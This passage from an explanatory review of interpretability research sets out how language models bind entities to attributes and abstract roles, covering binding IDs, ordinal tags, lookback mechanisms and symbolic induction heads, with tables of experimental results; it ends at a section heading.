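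The penalty that raises the full-stop results from 0% to nearly 90% shouldn't be able to create shared parts in a network that has none. McCoy and colleagues checked this with two networks whose codes they knew. One stored lists as a tensor product representation, and the other used a random, unrelated vector for every pairing of letter and position. Both copied lists almost perfectly, and the equation worked for both when it was fitted on all the pairings. When some pairings were left out, it still worked for the first network but failed completely for the second.

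Arithmetic is harder to interpret. The model may store a number differently in each position, so its representation of 4 in third place may not reveal how it represents 4 in second place. Or there may have been too little data to fit the equation, since there are only ten digits and the researchers had removed three from each position. Edits to numbers worked 97.8% of the time, but they used pairings of digit and position that had been used to fit the equation. The arithmetic evidence therefore supports the idea that the model has slots whose contents can be changed, but not that it represents a number the same way in every slot.

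The equation was fitted without these pairings, but GPT-OSS's training data presumably included most of the words in most of the roles. The test therefore shows that the model's codes for familiar pairings share parts, but leaves open whether the model can handle a new pairing. McCoy and colleagues note that networks often fail on new pairings, and suggest that a network may build compositional codes only for combinations that appeared in its training.

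### What the fit leaves open

Because the researchers supply the roles, a good fit can't establish which roles a network uses. A rich set of roles can always match the fit of a simpler one. If a network stored only positions from the left, both-ends roles would still fit it perfectly, because the equation can be fitted so that positions from the right have no effect. The best scheme for the Python task has 3,771 roles, and GPT-OSS may need far fewer. The researchers also used the same roles at every layer, though they think different layers probably hold different information.

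McCoy and colleagues reply that they wanted to know how networks store structure, which is easier to study when one already has a good idea of what they store. For that purpose, any set of roles that fits is enough. Finding the exact roles would require removing roles until accuracy fell, which they did not attempt. They also argue that the better schemes don't do better just because they have more roles. On syllogisms, a scheme with 1,772 task-specific roles outperformed one with 1,956 both-ends roles. On the Python task, a scheme with 99 roles slightly outperformed one with 1,329.

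A good fit doesn't show which type of code the model uses either, because holographic reduced representations and the other main vector symbolic architectures fit the same equation. McCoy and colleagues accept this, because their claim is about what these codes have in common, which is that each filler is combined with a role and the resulting vectors are added together.

The choice of tasks is a more serious limit. The sentences come from templates, and an ordinary program could solve every problem without error. These are the cases in which a symbolic description is most likely to succeed. Most uses of language also involve idioms, vague categories and guesses about what someone meant, and none of the experiments shows that a list of words and roles could replace a model's vectors in those cases. McCoy and colleagues name such cases as a goal for future work and suspect that the departures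 from exact symbols may help networks handle them.

The six-task experiment also covers only one language model, because it took more than 3,000 hours of computing on high-end chips. The closest follow-up, by Zhang and McCoy, shares an author with the original paper, and no independent group appears to have published a replication or a detailed critique since August 2026. Only part of the code was public when the original paper came out.

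Finally, DISCOVER describes vectors after the model has computed them. McCoy and colleagues compare this to studying a feather's structure without asking how feathers grow. The edits show that GPT-OSS's answers depend on these role-filler pairs, but they don't show which attention heads write "clever" into the vector at "doctor" or how the model later retrieves it.

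## How models link an entity to its attribute

The edits to GPT-OSS change its answers, but they don't reveal how the model finds a word's partner when a question comes. Feng and Steinhardt studied that step in short texts like the one about Alice and Bob. On their account, each pair shares a tag, or binding ID: tag 0 for Alice and France, and tag 1 for Bob and Thailand. The model adds the tag to the vectors at both words, and it answers a question about Bob by finding the country with the matching tag. For a country a with tag k, the formula is

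Γ(a, k) = f(a) + b(k)

where f(a) is a vector for the country, b(k) is a vector for the tag, and Γ(a, k) is everything at the country's token that affects the answer. A formula of the same form applies to people, with its own f and b. Tag 1 is therefore a pair of vectors, one for Bob and one for Thailand. The two need not look alike, as long as the model treats them as a match.

### Swapping, moving and exchanging

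Most of the experiments used LLaMA-30b, an open model with about 30 billion parameters. The text said that each person lived in the capital of some country, and the model had to name the city. Bob lived in the capital of Thailand, so the right answer for him was "Bangkok".

In the first experiment, Feng and Steinhardt copied vectors from one text into another. Suppose a second text puts Carol in Peru and Dave in Chile. If the account is right, the vector at "Peru" contains Peru and tag 0, so copying it over the vector at "France" should make the model place Alice in Peru and still place Bob in Thailand. Such swaps worked as predicted. When the researchers also copied the vector at "Carol" over the one at "Alice", the model answered a question about Carol with Peru's capital, but gave every city roughly equal probability when asked about Alice. They held the other vectors in the text fixed,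 so the copied vector couldn't affect the answer by changing later ones.

The second experiment tested whether the model pairs people with countries by their positions in the text. LLaMA models use position only when computing attention scores, so researchers can make attention treat a vector as if it came from elsewhere in the text. Feng and Steinhardt gradually moved the apparent positions of the two people's vectors past each other, then did the same with the countries. The answers hardly changed, though they would have reversed if position determined the pairing. Countries that appeared to come later did become more likely answers, whichever person the question was about, and the researchers corrected their accuracy scores for this.

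The third experiment exchanged the tags themselves. Feng and Steinhardt averaged the vectors of many first countries, did the same for many second countries, and subtracted the first average from the second. The parts that represent the countries cancel out, which leaves an estimate of b(1) − b(0). Adding this difference at "France" and subtracting it at "Thailand" should exchange their tags while leaving both countries in place. The table gives the share of answers that were right according to the original text.

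| Change to the vectors | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Exchange the countries' tags | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Exchange the people's tags | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Exchange both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Use random vectors of the same length | 0.97–0.98 | 1.00 |

A model guessing between the two cities would score about 0.5. Scores near zero mean the model reliably gave the other person's city. Swapping both sides restores the correct answers because Alice and France then share tag 1.

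The new pairing also carried over into further reasoning. A harder task gave the colour that the inhabitant of each city liked and asked for a person's favourite colour. LLaMA-65b scored 0.73 and 0.79 for the two people without an exchange, between 0.24 and 0.28 after an exchange on one side, and 0.71 and 0.77 after an exchange on both.

### Borrowed tags, close tags and a task without tags

If tags don't depend on content, tags from one task should work in another. Feng and Steinhardt erased the tags from capitals-task texts with three people, and accuracy fell to about one in three, the rate expected from guessing. They then added tags from the same task or from others. Tags from the capitals task itself gave an accuracy of 0.88. Tags from texts that list all the people before all the countries gave 0.87, so a person and their country don't have to appear in the same clause. Tags from texts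 about favourite foods gave 0.80, and those from coloured shapes 0.71. Tags from short biographies gave only 0.47, and random vectors 0.31. The code is therefore largely shared between tasks. Exchanging tags also worked better in larger models of the LLaMA and Pythia families.

In LLaMA-13b, the researchers made new tags by mixing the differences between existing ones. Many mixtures worked, even with negative weights, as long as the two tags were far enough apart. When they were close, accuracy fell to about 50%. These tags can therefore be more or less distinct from each other, unlike record numbers in a computer, which are all equally distinct.

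In at least one task, a model called tulu-13b didn't use tags. It had to label film reviews using options listed before the review, for example C for "Negative" and A for "Positive". Feng and Steinhardt made a second version with the letters swapped, then copied only the vectors at the end of the option words from one version to the other. Nearly all the answers switched to the other letter. Copying tags would not have changed the answers, because both versions have the same option words in the same order. The model had evidently stored the letter itself in the option's vector, which Feng and Steinhardt call direct binding.

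### Why addition is enough when tokens stay separate

Addition works here, even though it lost the arrangement of "cats chase dogs". A small example with three numbers per vector shows why. The first two numbers stand for the countries and the third for the tag.

```
                         France   Thailand   tag
vector at "France"          1         0       −1
vector at "Thailand"        0         1        1
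sum of the two              1         1        0
```

Suppose the question about Bob produces the query (0, 0, 5), so only the tag affects the scores. The scores are −5 for "France" and 5 for "Thailand". When these are converted to weights, "Thailand" gets more than 99.99% of the total. The head then copies that token's first two numbers, (0, 1), which are the code for Thailand.

If the tags were −0.1 and 0.1, the scores would be −0.5 and 0.5. "Thailand" would get only 73% of the weight, and the head would copy a blend of the two countries. This may be why the model confuses close tags. Feng and Steinhardt speculate that attention heads compare tags this way, but didn't identify the heads.

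The last row of the example would be the same if France had tag 1 and Thailand had tag −1, so simply adding both pairs into one vector loses the information about which tag belongs to which country. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) compares ways to keep this information. One is to pass the two items through different matrices before adding them, and another is the outer product, which is the tensor product used in Smolensky's code. In both methods, an item's role changes what it contributes to the sum. In Feng and Steinhardt's formula, by contrast, France contributes the same vector f(France) whatever its tag.

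A model can store pairs of entities and attributes by adding matching tags to their vectors. Attention later multiplies each token's content by a weight that depends on how well the tags match, which lets the model retrieve the right pair. This works only if the pairs are stored at separate tokens. A full stop whose vector holds a whole sentence needs something like Smolensky's tensor products, so the same model can use additive tags at some tokens and tensor products at others.

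### Tags that count

Feng and Steinhardt numbered their tags only to tell them apart. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui found in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) that the numbering corresponds to something inside the model. They gave the model texts that listed seven objects in seven boxes, starting with coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H, and asked what one of the boxes contained.

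Dai and colleagues collected the vectors at the box's letter in the question and looked for the directions along which these varied most. In the middle layers of Llama2-7B, boxes lined up along one direction in the order they were mentioned, regardless of their letters. The researchers then changed the vector for Box Z in steps along this direction. After one step the model answered "stone" instead of "coffee", and after two steps it answered "map". On average, each object's score peaked at about the step that matched its place in the list. Models from the Llama 3, Qwen and Pythia families had the same kind of subspace.

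The steps were not exact. In one text, six steps gave stone, map, map, string, watch and meat, repeating the map and skipping the coat, which was fourth in the list. Dai and colleagues explain that each place in the list occupies a range along the direction, so a step can stay within a range or jump over one.

Order of mention differs from location in the text. A long introduction moves every box to a later token, but Box Z is still the first one mentioned. This distinction also explains why Feng and Steinhardt saw so little effect when they changed the vectors' apparent positions in LLaMA-30b. The vectors already encoded the order of mention before the change.

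When each person has several attributes, a single number isn't enough to link each attribute to its person and relation. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) used texts in which, for example, Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. In Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B, the vectors at the city names formed a rough grid, with one direction for the person's number and another for the relation's. Berlin's place in the grid is person 2 (Jose) and relation 2 (where he lives).

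To test whether the model uses the grid, Dai and colleagues moved a city's vector to thousands of points on it and asked the model an analogy question (Sean is to Perm as Jose is to what?). The city scored highest when its vector was in its own cell, and its score declined smoothly as the vector moved away. Disturbing the vectors within this subspace reduced accuracy, but doing so in a random subspace had little or no effect.

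The grid seems to reflect the text rather than stereotypes the model has learned. When a text implied that a chief executive was female, the researchers could identify the right person from the vector at "female" with 94% accuracy, compared with 95% for texts that fitted the stereotype. But order doesn't fully determine the relation number. Relations with similar meanings, such as working as a coach and serving as an editor, had similar positions on the grid.

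The evidence that different subjects share one grid is weaker. A grid fitted to one subject, such as cities, often predicted the numbers poorly for another. Shifting the vectors improved the predictions, which the researchers take as evidence of a common structure. However, their formula calculates a separate shift for every cell, which would line up the cells' averages even if the two grids had nothing in common.

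### Twenty pairs instead of two

Most of Feng and Steinhardt's experiments used two or three pairs. *Mixing Mechanisms* extends the test to 20 pairs and finds that retrieval by order becomes unreliable in the middle of the list. Its main experiment uses two texts chosen so that different ways of finding the answer give different results.

| | First text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
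| Pair 2 | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
| Pair 3 | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
| Pair 4 | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Answer | tea | pie |

The researchers copied the vector at the last token of the second text into the first, at the last layer before the model retrieves its answer. The result depends on what this vector contains:

- If it means "the second pair", the model should answer "jam". This is the positional mechanism.
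- If it means "the pair with Ann", the answer should be "ale". This is the lexical mechanism, which needs no number because Ann herself serves as the label.
- If it points to the word "pie", the answer should be "pie". This is the reflexive mechanism.

With 20 pairs, the copied position almost fully determined Gemma 2 2B's answer when it was at the beginning or end of the list, but it accounted for only about 20% of answers when it was in the middle. Many of the other answers came from neighbouring pairs, as if the model represented the position only roughly. Nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters showed the same pattern, and the copied position accounted for fewer answers in the middle as the list grew from 3 pairs to 20.

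The reflexive mechanism is useful because information in these models moves only from earlier tokens to later ones. In "Tim loves tea", the vector at "Tim" can't contain tea, so searching for a vector that contains tea would never find the answer to "Who loves tea?" Instead, the vector at "tea" stores a pointer to "Tim", which the model retrieves when it processes the question and follows back to the name. As this predicts, models relied more on the reflexive mechanism when the answer came first in its group and more on the lexical one when the answer came last.

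But "pie" was also the answer to the second text, so the copied vector might have contained the word itself. The researchers therefore replaced "pie" in the second text with "cod", a word missing from the first. Copying the vector no longer produced the second text's answer, as expected if the vector was a pointer, since the first text had no "cod" to point to. Making the same copy one layer later did produce "cod", so the model could name a food that was not in the first text.

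To see how the mechanisms combine, the researchers gave each pair i a score:

score(i) = w_pos · N(i) + w_lex (if i is the lexical pair) + w_ref (if i is the reflexive pair)

Here N is a bell curve centred on the copied position, and it is wider when that position is in the middle of the list. The weights are fitted to the model's behaviour. The predicted probabilities had a similarity of 0.95 to those of Gemma 2 2B, where 1 means identical. An alternative that assigned all the probability to the copied position scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for treating all pairs as equally likely.

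The rival model did so badly partly because it could not represent uncertainty about position. With the bell curve but without the other two mechanisms, the similarity was between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on which member of the group the question asked for. So order explains a good deal even in long lists, provided it is treated as approximate. In ordinary text, all three mechanisms also lead to the same answer. When the researchers made position and one other mechanism lead to the same answer, Gemma consistently gave that answer.

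Long texts weaken this support. When the researchers inserted up to 10,000 tokens of sentences that mention no people or objects, the lexical mechanism lost influence, and positions in the first half of the list, apart from the first, became almost useless. The researchers suggest this may be why language models often overlook information in the middle of long documents.

### Lookbacks

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces the order numbers through a whole computation. In its stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the model must say what one of them believes a container holds. If a character couldn't see the other's actions, the right answer about the other's container is "unknown". The main experiments used Llama-3-70B and 80 stories for which it answered correctly.

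Prakash and colleagues describe a recurring pattern that they call a lookback. The model makes two copies of a piece of information, such as "first character". One copy, the address, goes to an earlier token, next to content that may be useful later. The other, the pointer, goes to a later token. When attention matches the pointer with the address, it brings the content forward to the later token. Labeling content in advance helps because the model processes text from left to right and reaches the content before the question.

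Suppose Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla then fills a cup with coffee. To say what Carla believes is in the cup, the model uses two lookbacks. In the first, it uses the numbers for "second character" and "second object" to find the number for "second drink". In the second, it uses that number to find the word "coffee".

The clearest evidence comes from the second lookback. The researchers wrote another story with the characters and containers in reverse order and new drinks, so that the answer was "tea", the first drink mentioned. They then copied the vector at the last token into the original story. The model should answer "tea" if the vector contained that word, but if it contained "first drink", the model should answer "beer", the original story's first drink, which is wrong for both stories. Copies from layers 34 to 52 produced "beer", and copies from after layer 56 produced "tea",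 so the model had evidently replaced the drink's position with the word between those layers.

A third lookback seems to handle sentences such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions". Prakash and colleagues copied vectors from a story in which one character could see the other into a story in which he couldn't. Copying the vectors of the sentence about seeing changed the answer only between layers 10 and 23, and copying those of the question and answer changed it only after layer 31. Between layers 24 and 31, they had to copy both. This would happen if a pointer in one place had to match an address in the other, but any other computation split between the two places could give the same result. The researchers are unsure what this lookback retrieves.

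Order works best for the first and last characters, and these stories have only two. They therefore don't show whether a model could use order to keep track of many characters.

### Tags in pictures

Models that answer questions about images must also distinguish a red square and a blue circle from a blue square and a red circle. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) notes that they are worse at this than people, especially when objects are crowded together or share features. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and Webb, 2025) found that Qwen2-VL-7B tags each object by its position in the image. One group of attention heads, mostly in layers 18 to 21, computes the target object's position. Another group, in layers 21 to 27, uses that position to retrieve the object's colour and shape.

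Assouel and colleagues exchanged these tags much as Feng and Steinhardt did in text. They averaged the difference between the attention keys at two places in a grid of four objects, then added it at one object and subtracted it at the other. When they did this in layers 21 to 28, the model gave the other object's colour 93% to 99% of the time. They traced many of the model's mistakes with crowded or similar objects to failures of the same mechanism.

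The tags come mainly from the vision encoder, the part of the model that turns the image into vectors for the language model. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested five models on images of three objects in a row or column. Swapping the vectors of the left and right objects did not reliably change the answer unless the researchers also swapped the strips of background around them, so the information about position extends well beyond the objects. When they removed this information, accuracy dropped but stayed above chance, because the middle layers of the language model could rebuild some of the order.

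Cui and colleagues then strengthened the place directions throughout the models' representations of photographs of everyday scenes. Accuracy on questions about left, right, above and below rose from 60% to 82% for Qwen2-VL-2B and from 53% to 72% for Gemma 3 4B. Strengthening random directions raised accuracy only to 65% and 57%. All these figures are inflated because the researchers chose the best strength for each question, but the gains persisted when they chose the strength using other images. Few of the studies of text have shown that a binding mechanism explains a model's errors well enough to correct them.

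### Variable, address or ordinal number

The variable "Bob's country" is not the tag but the part of the vector at "Thailand" that represents the country, since overwriting that part with Peru changes Bob's country to Peru. No fixed place in the network holds this variable, and the model finds it by locating whichever token has the right tag.

The subspace that holds the tag is itself an approximate variable. It can hold 0, 1 or 2, and researchers can change the number without changing the country. The steps from box to box show that its value is usually an ordinal number. But mixtures of tags also work, and similar relations have similar numbers. In images the value is a place, which, unlike a record number, is also a fact about the object.

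The tag functions like an address, but it may not give a location. Wattenberg and Viégas distinguish a pointer, which gives a location, from an identifier, which two records share, as in a database. Feng and Steinhardt's tags are identifiers, because moving the vectors had little effect. Most of the "addresses" in Prakash and colleagues' work are also identifiers, which attention finds by matching order numbers. The reflexive mechanism is closer to a pointer, because it leads to one particular word and fails when that word is missing.

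For text, the link is therefore best described as an ordinal number used as an identifier. Wattenberg and Viégas warn that methods that search for meaningful features may miss such identifiers, because an identifier's vector needn't stand for anything in the text. These identifiers are also less precise than database keys. A database finds the tenth of 20 records as reliably as the first, but a language model's representation of "tenth" also covers the ninth and eleventh, so the model needs the names to determine which one the question is about.

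## How models turn tokens into abstract roles

In the story about Alice and Bob, the text states which country belongs to which person. Other patterns depend only on how the words relate to each other. After "iac ilege iac" and "ptest yi ptest", people continue "ks ixe" with "ks", because the third item repeats the first. The tokens "iac" and "ptest" share nothing except their place in the pattern, so following the rule requires treating them alike.

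Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, traced how language models complete patterns that follow one of two rules, ABA or ABB. The letters stand for roles, which the researchers fill with random tokens. Each prompt contains two complete examples of one rule and a third for the model to finish. Llama-3.1 70B, the main model in the study, was right 95% of the time.

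Marcus and other psychologists had used similar patterns in a 1999 study of seven-month-old infants as evidence that people process symbols. The task also resembles Marcus's test with "a blicket is a …" because the token combinations are new, although each token presumably appeared in the model's training data.

### One prompt in three stages

Each prompt separates its items with a caret and puts every example on its own line.

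```
iac ^ ilege ^ iac
ptest ^ yi ^ ptest
ks ^ ixe ^
```

According to Yang and colleagues, three groups of attention heads produce the answer.

1. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads act at the third item of each example. At the second "iac", they find the matching token earlier in the line and write a vector that stands for role A. They write nearly the same vector at the second "ptest". If the first line had been "ilege iac iac", they would have written the vector for role B.
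2. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads act at the last caret, where the model has to produce its answer. They attend to the third items of the two examples and copy the role they find there, which amounts to predicting that the next item has role A.
3. In later layers, retrieval heads look for the item with role A in the unfinished line. They find "ks" and copy it into the answer.

The model therefore computes a role first and then retrieves the token, much as Llama-3-70B computed "first drink" before "beer" in the stories about beliefs. The last stage works only if the vector for "ks" already contains a mark for role A. Yang and colleagues assume that the model adds this mark, which would be similar to Feng and Steinhardt's tags, but they did not test this assumption.

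### Matching by identity, copying position

The abstraction heads have to use a token's identity to find its match without copying that identity. An attention head can do this because it has separate matrices for choosing where to attend and what to copy. If the query and key matrices read the token's identity and the value matrix reads only the token's position in its line, the head finds the match by identity but copies only the position.

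Suppose each vector has two numbers for identity and two for place.

```
                 identity     place
first "iac"       (1, 0)      (1, 0)
"ilege"           (0, 1)      (0, 1)
second "iac"      (1, 0)      (0, 0)
```

Let the query at the second "iac" be five times its identity, (5, 0). The scores are 5 for the first "iac", 0 for "ilege" and 5 for the second "iac", which matches itself. Converting the scores to weights gives each "iac" almost exactly half. The head copies the places in those proportions and outputs about (0.5, 0). With "ilege iac iac" it would output about (0, 0.5). The tokens "ptest" and "yi" have different identities, but they would produce the same two outputs.

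Yang and colleagues took this idea from the abstractor, a modified transformer whose designers kept the tokens' identities out of the vectors that attention copies. Llama's design doesn't require this, so a head that works this way must have learned it in training.

### Giving the same token two roles

To find heads that carry roles rather than tokens, the researchers built pairs of prompts in which the same tokens have different roles.

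```
ABA prompt:   iac ilege iac     ptest yi ptest     ks ixe …    answer: ks
ABB prompt:   ilege iac iac     yi ptest ptest     ixe ks …    answer: ks
```

The third item of each example is the same token in both prompts, and so is the answer. Suppose researchers copy a head's output at these third items from the ABB prompt into the ABA prompt. If the output represents the token, the model's answer shouldn't change. But if it represents the role, the model should treat the examples as ABB and shift towards "ixe". Copying the answer from the ABB prompt couldn't cause this shift, because "ixe" is wrong for both original prompts.

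The causal mediation score measures how far the model moves. It uses logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before converting them to probabilities:

score = (logit of "ixe" − logit of "ks") after the patch − (the same difference) before the patch

For example, suppose the logits are 10 for "ixe" and 14 for "ks" before the patch, and 10.5 and 13.5 after it. The score is −3 − (−4) = 1. The odds in favour of "ks" have fallen from about 55:1 to about 20:1, but "ks" is still the model's answer. A positive score therefore means that a head shifts the logits in the predicted direction, but not necessarily enough to change the model's answer. In Llama-3.1 70B, even the strongest heads scored only around 1.

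The researchers identified symbol abstraction heads by patching the third items of the examples, and symbolic induction heads by patching the last caret, selecting the heads with significant scores in each case. To find the retrieval heads, they used two prompts with the same rule and swapped only the last two tokens, "ks" and "ixe". The role to predict is the same in both prompts but the token is different, so a patch at the last caret should affect only heads that carry the token.

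The three groups of heads appeared in the predicted order, in early, middle and later layers. To rule out chance, Yang and colleagues shuffled the scores 5,000 times and kept only heads that scored above a threshold shuffled scores would rarely exceed anywhere in the model.

### Where the heads attend and what they carry

The patching results show where information about roles has an effect, but not how the heads compute it. The attention patterns fit the account well. Abstraction heads attended from the third item to the first in ABA examples and to the second in ABB examples. Induction heads attended from the last caret to the third items, and retrieval heads attended from the last caret to the token that came next in the answer. The patterns for abstraction and induction heads were clearer in the second example than in the first.

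Yang and colleagues then measured how similar each group's vectors were across prompts. If the vectors encode only roles, all vectors for role A should be similar, whatever the tokens. If they encode only tokens, vectors should be similar only when the token is the same. The table gives the correlation between the observed similarities and each prediction.

| Vectors | Predicted from roles | Predicted from tokens |
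|---|---|---|
| Abstraction heads, queries | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Abstraction heads, keys | 0.62 | 0.22 |
| Abstraction heads, values | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Abstraction heads, outputs | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Induction heads, outputs | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Retrieval heads, queries | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| Retrieval heads, outputs | 0.11 | 0.35 |

The overall progression from tokens to roles and back to tokens matches the prediction. The keys of the abstraction heads fit less well. They should carry token identity so that the query can match them, but they follow the role prediction more closely than the identity prediction. They may contain both kinds of information, since a head can match identities even if identity accounts for only a small part of the key.

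In each of the three groups, switching off the highest-scoring heads quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to almost zero. When the researchers instead switched off the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, they had to disable nearly all of the model's 5,120 heads to get the same result. The model therefore depends on the highest-scoring heads for this task. But switching off a head removes everything it does, so this test can't confirm that these heads contribute roles.

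### Symbolic induction heads and function vectors

Language models also have ordinary induction heads, which continue repeated text. If "ks" came before "ixe" earlier in a prompt and "ks" appears again, the head finds the earlier "ks" and predicts "ixe". Symbolic induction heads seem to be mostly different heads. Yang and colleagues scored every head on ordinary induction using a repeated sequence of 50 random tokens, and these scores had a correlation of only 0.11 with the heads' scores on symbolic induction.

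The correlation with function-vector heads, whose outputs carry the task from one prompt to another, was 0.86. The first version of the paper, which covered only Llama3-70B, reported 0.13 and 0.82. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) describes symbolic induction heads as function-vector heads under another name.

The overlap suggests how a model might compute a function vector. When Yang and colleagues looked for function-vector heads at the third items rather than at the last caret, the function-vector scores correlated with the abstraction-head scores (0.47) but hardly with the induction-head scores (0.06). They infer that abstraction heads identify the pattern in each example and that induction heads then combine the results.

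Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, tested whether one vector can replace the other, which a correlation between scores doesn't show. The test used Gemma 2-2B, a much smaller model. Without examples, the prompt doesn't indicate the rule, and the model gave the ABA answer only 1% of the time. Adding a function vector for ABA at the last token raised this to 86%. When Wessel also disabled the retrieval heads, it fell to 13%, as one would expect if those heads turn the predicted role into a token. Disabling the induction heads reduced it only to 65%, and had no effect for ABB, so the function vector largely replaced them.

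However, Wessel had to multiply the function vector by 25, because at its original strength it raised accuracy only to 2%. The retrieval heads can evidently respond to this kind of signal, but the experiment doesn't reproduce the model's normal state.

### Other models, other relations and images

The published paper covers 13 models from four families. All the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models did the task almost perfectly with ten examples and had significant heads of all three kinds. The four GPT-2 models did poorly. They had very few abstraction heads for ABA and none for ABB, although some of their heads passed the tests for the two later stages. Passing those tests therefore doesn't show that a model has the whole mechanism.

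Wessel found the three stages again in Gemma 2-2B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B, and tracked how they changed with more examples. With one example, Gemma got only 17% of ABA prompts right, but most of its leading heads were already detectable. From one example to ten, the heads' scores rose up to eightfold, while the most important heads stayed largely the same.

Copying the outputs of all three groups from a ten-example prompt into a one-example prompt raised Gemma's accuracy on ABA from 17% to 88%. In prompts without examples, copying the outputs of 7 induction heads and 9 retrieval heads raised it from 1% to 56%. Given the same two tokens, the model answered with the first when the outputs came from an ABA prompt and with the second when they came from an ABB prompt. These experiments measure changes in the model's answers, while the mediation score measures only shifts in its preferences.

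Transformers may not need all three stages to do the task. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small transformers on it from scratch. These models developed abstraction heads but no symbolic induction or retrieval heads. Instead, they applied the rule by rotating subspaces at the last token.

ABA and ABB involve only one relation, sameness, so Yang and colleagues added two tasks to the published version. In letter-string analogies, the model had to replace a letter with the next or previous one, as in [i j k] → [i j l]. In verbal analogies, it had to give a synonym or an antonym. The researchers again built pairs with the same answer, such as "lazy : idle" and "energetic : idle". Llama-3.1 70B had heads with significant scores for all three stages in both tasks.

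But the heads were often different ones. The table gives the correlation between heads' scores for the two rules or relations within each task.

| Rules or relations compared | Abstraction heads | Induction heads | Retrieval heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA and ABB | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| Next and previous letter | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.94 |
| Synonym and antonym | 0.19 | −0.63 | 0.46 |

The −0.63 means that heads with a strong effect for synonyms tended to have a weak or opposite effect for antonyms. A general-purpose mechanism for predicting the next symbol would use the same heads for both. In Gemma, Wessel found the same leading induction and retrieval heads for letter strings as for ABA and ABB, but different abstraction heads. This makes sense if detecting that a letter has advanced by one requires a different mechanism from detecting that two tokens match.

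The new tasks need a further step because the answer isn't in the prompt. In the letter task, the MLPs had most of their effect after the retrieval heads appeared, which suggests that the model first fetches the old letter and then changes it.

Assouel and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the language-model study, used the same score on images. They showed Qwen2-VL-7B two objects with a caption that described one of them, and the model had to describe the other. They then copied in heads' outputs at the last token from an image with the objects swapped. The right answer was the same for both images, but if a copied head carried the target's position, the model should describe the object already in the caption. They used this effect to identify the heads that compute positions. *Language Elicits Emergent Symbol Processing in Vision Foundation Models* looks for similar stages inside a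 vision network that also receives a question. By the middle layer, the network's activations separate scenes that contain the object in question from scenes that don't.

### How abstract the roles are

An exact variable for the role would have the same value whichever tokens filled it. In Llama-3.1 70B, the outputs of the abstraction and induction heads were more similar when the prompts shared tokens, so those outputs still contain some information about the tokens.

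Part of each output could still encode the role in a way that doesn't depend on the tokens. Yang and colleagues trained a linear probe to tell role A from role B on one set of tokens and tested it on entirely different tokens. It was 98.6% accurate for the abstraction heads and 98.1% for the induction heads. So the role can be read without knowing the tokens, but this doesn't show whether later heads use only that part of the output.

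Wessel tests this more directly by patching between prompts with no tokens in common. The table shows accuracy on one-example ABA prompts after copying in only the induction heads' outputs from a ten-example prompt.

| Model | No patch | Patch from a prompt with shared tokens | Patch from a prompt with different tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 60% | 83% | 83% |
| Gemma 2-2B | 17% | 71% | 54% |
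| Qwen 3-4B | 27% | 83% | 56% |

In Llama, the traces did not affect the benefit. Different tokens gave only about 69% of the improvement in Gemma and 52% in Qwen. The role signal therefore does well in Llama on the test that operations should treat all values alike, but only partly passes in Gemma and Qwen.

The signal may also depend on how the prompt is written. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) reports that function vectors for the same concept are nearly at right angles when they come from different formats, such as open-ended and multiple-choice questions. The heads that represent a concept consistently across formats differ from those that drive the answer. Yang and colleagues used one layout for all their ABA and ABB prompts, so their symbolic induction heads might carry "role A in this layout" rather than role A in general.

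A more basic problem is that the experiments use only two rules, and in both, the first item of a line always has role A and the second always has role B. The experiments therefore can't distinguish a variable called A from the instruction "copy the first item", which resembles the copying tasks that Todd and colleagues captured with function vectors. The finding that abstraction heads' values carry roles is ambiguous in the same way, because the researchers measured those values at the first two items, where role and position coincide.

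Yang and colleagues used longer rules (AABA, ABCB and ABCC) to study how symbolic induction heads choose where to attend. If the heads predict each role from the one before it, their queries and keys should represent the preceding role. Instead, similarities among the queries and among the keys matched an item's position in its example much better, with correlations of 0.63 for queries and 0.73 for keys, against 0.33 and 0.29 for the preceding role. So the heads seem to find the corresponding position in earlier examples and copy the role stored there. This mechanism is simpler than the name "symbolic induction" suggests, though it still uses an indirect reference that is largely independent of the tokens. The evidence best supports an ordinal tag, like the ones that link people to countries, but here the model can assign the tag by comparing tokens.

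In the first version of their paper, Yang and colleagues wrote that the model probably carries out the three stages only approximately. In the published version, they left open how exact the stages are and noted that human reasoning also varies with its content. Their error analysis fits the idea of an approximate variable. The similarities among the induction heads' outputs had a correlation with the role prediction of 0.63 on prompts that Llama-3.1 70B answered correctly and 0.49 on prompts that it got wrong.

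## When variables form: networks trained from scratch

Researchers can't easily tell from a finished model such as Llama-3.1 70B when its roles formed, or whether different training text would have produced them. These questions are easier to study in small networks, because researchers can write every training example, save the network at any step, and retrain it after changing one feature of the data or design.

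### Following a chain of assignments

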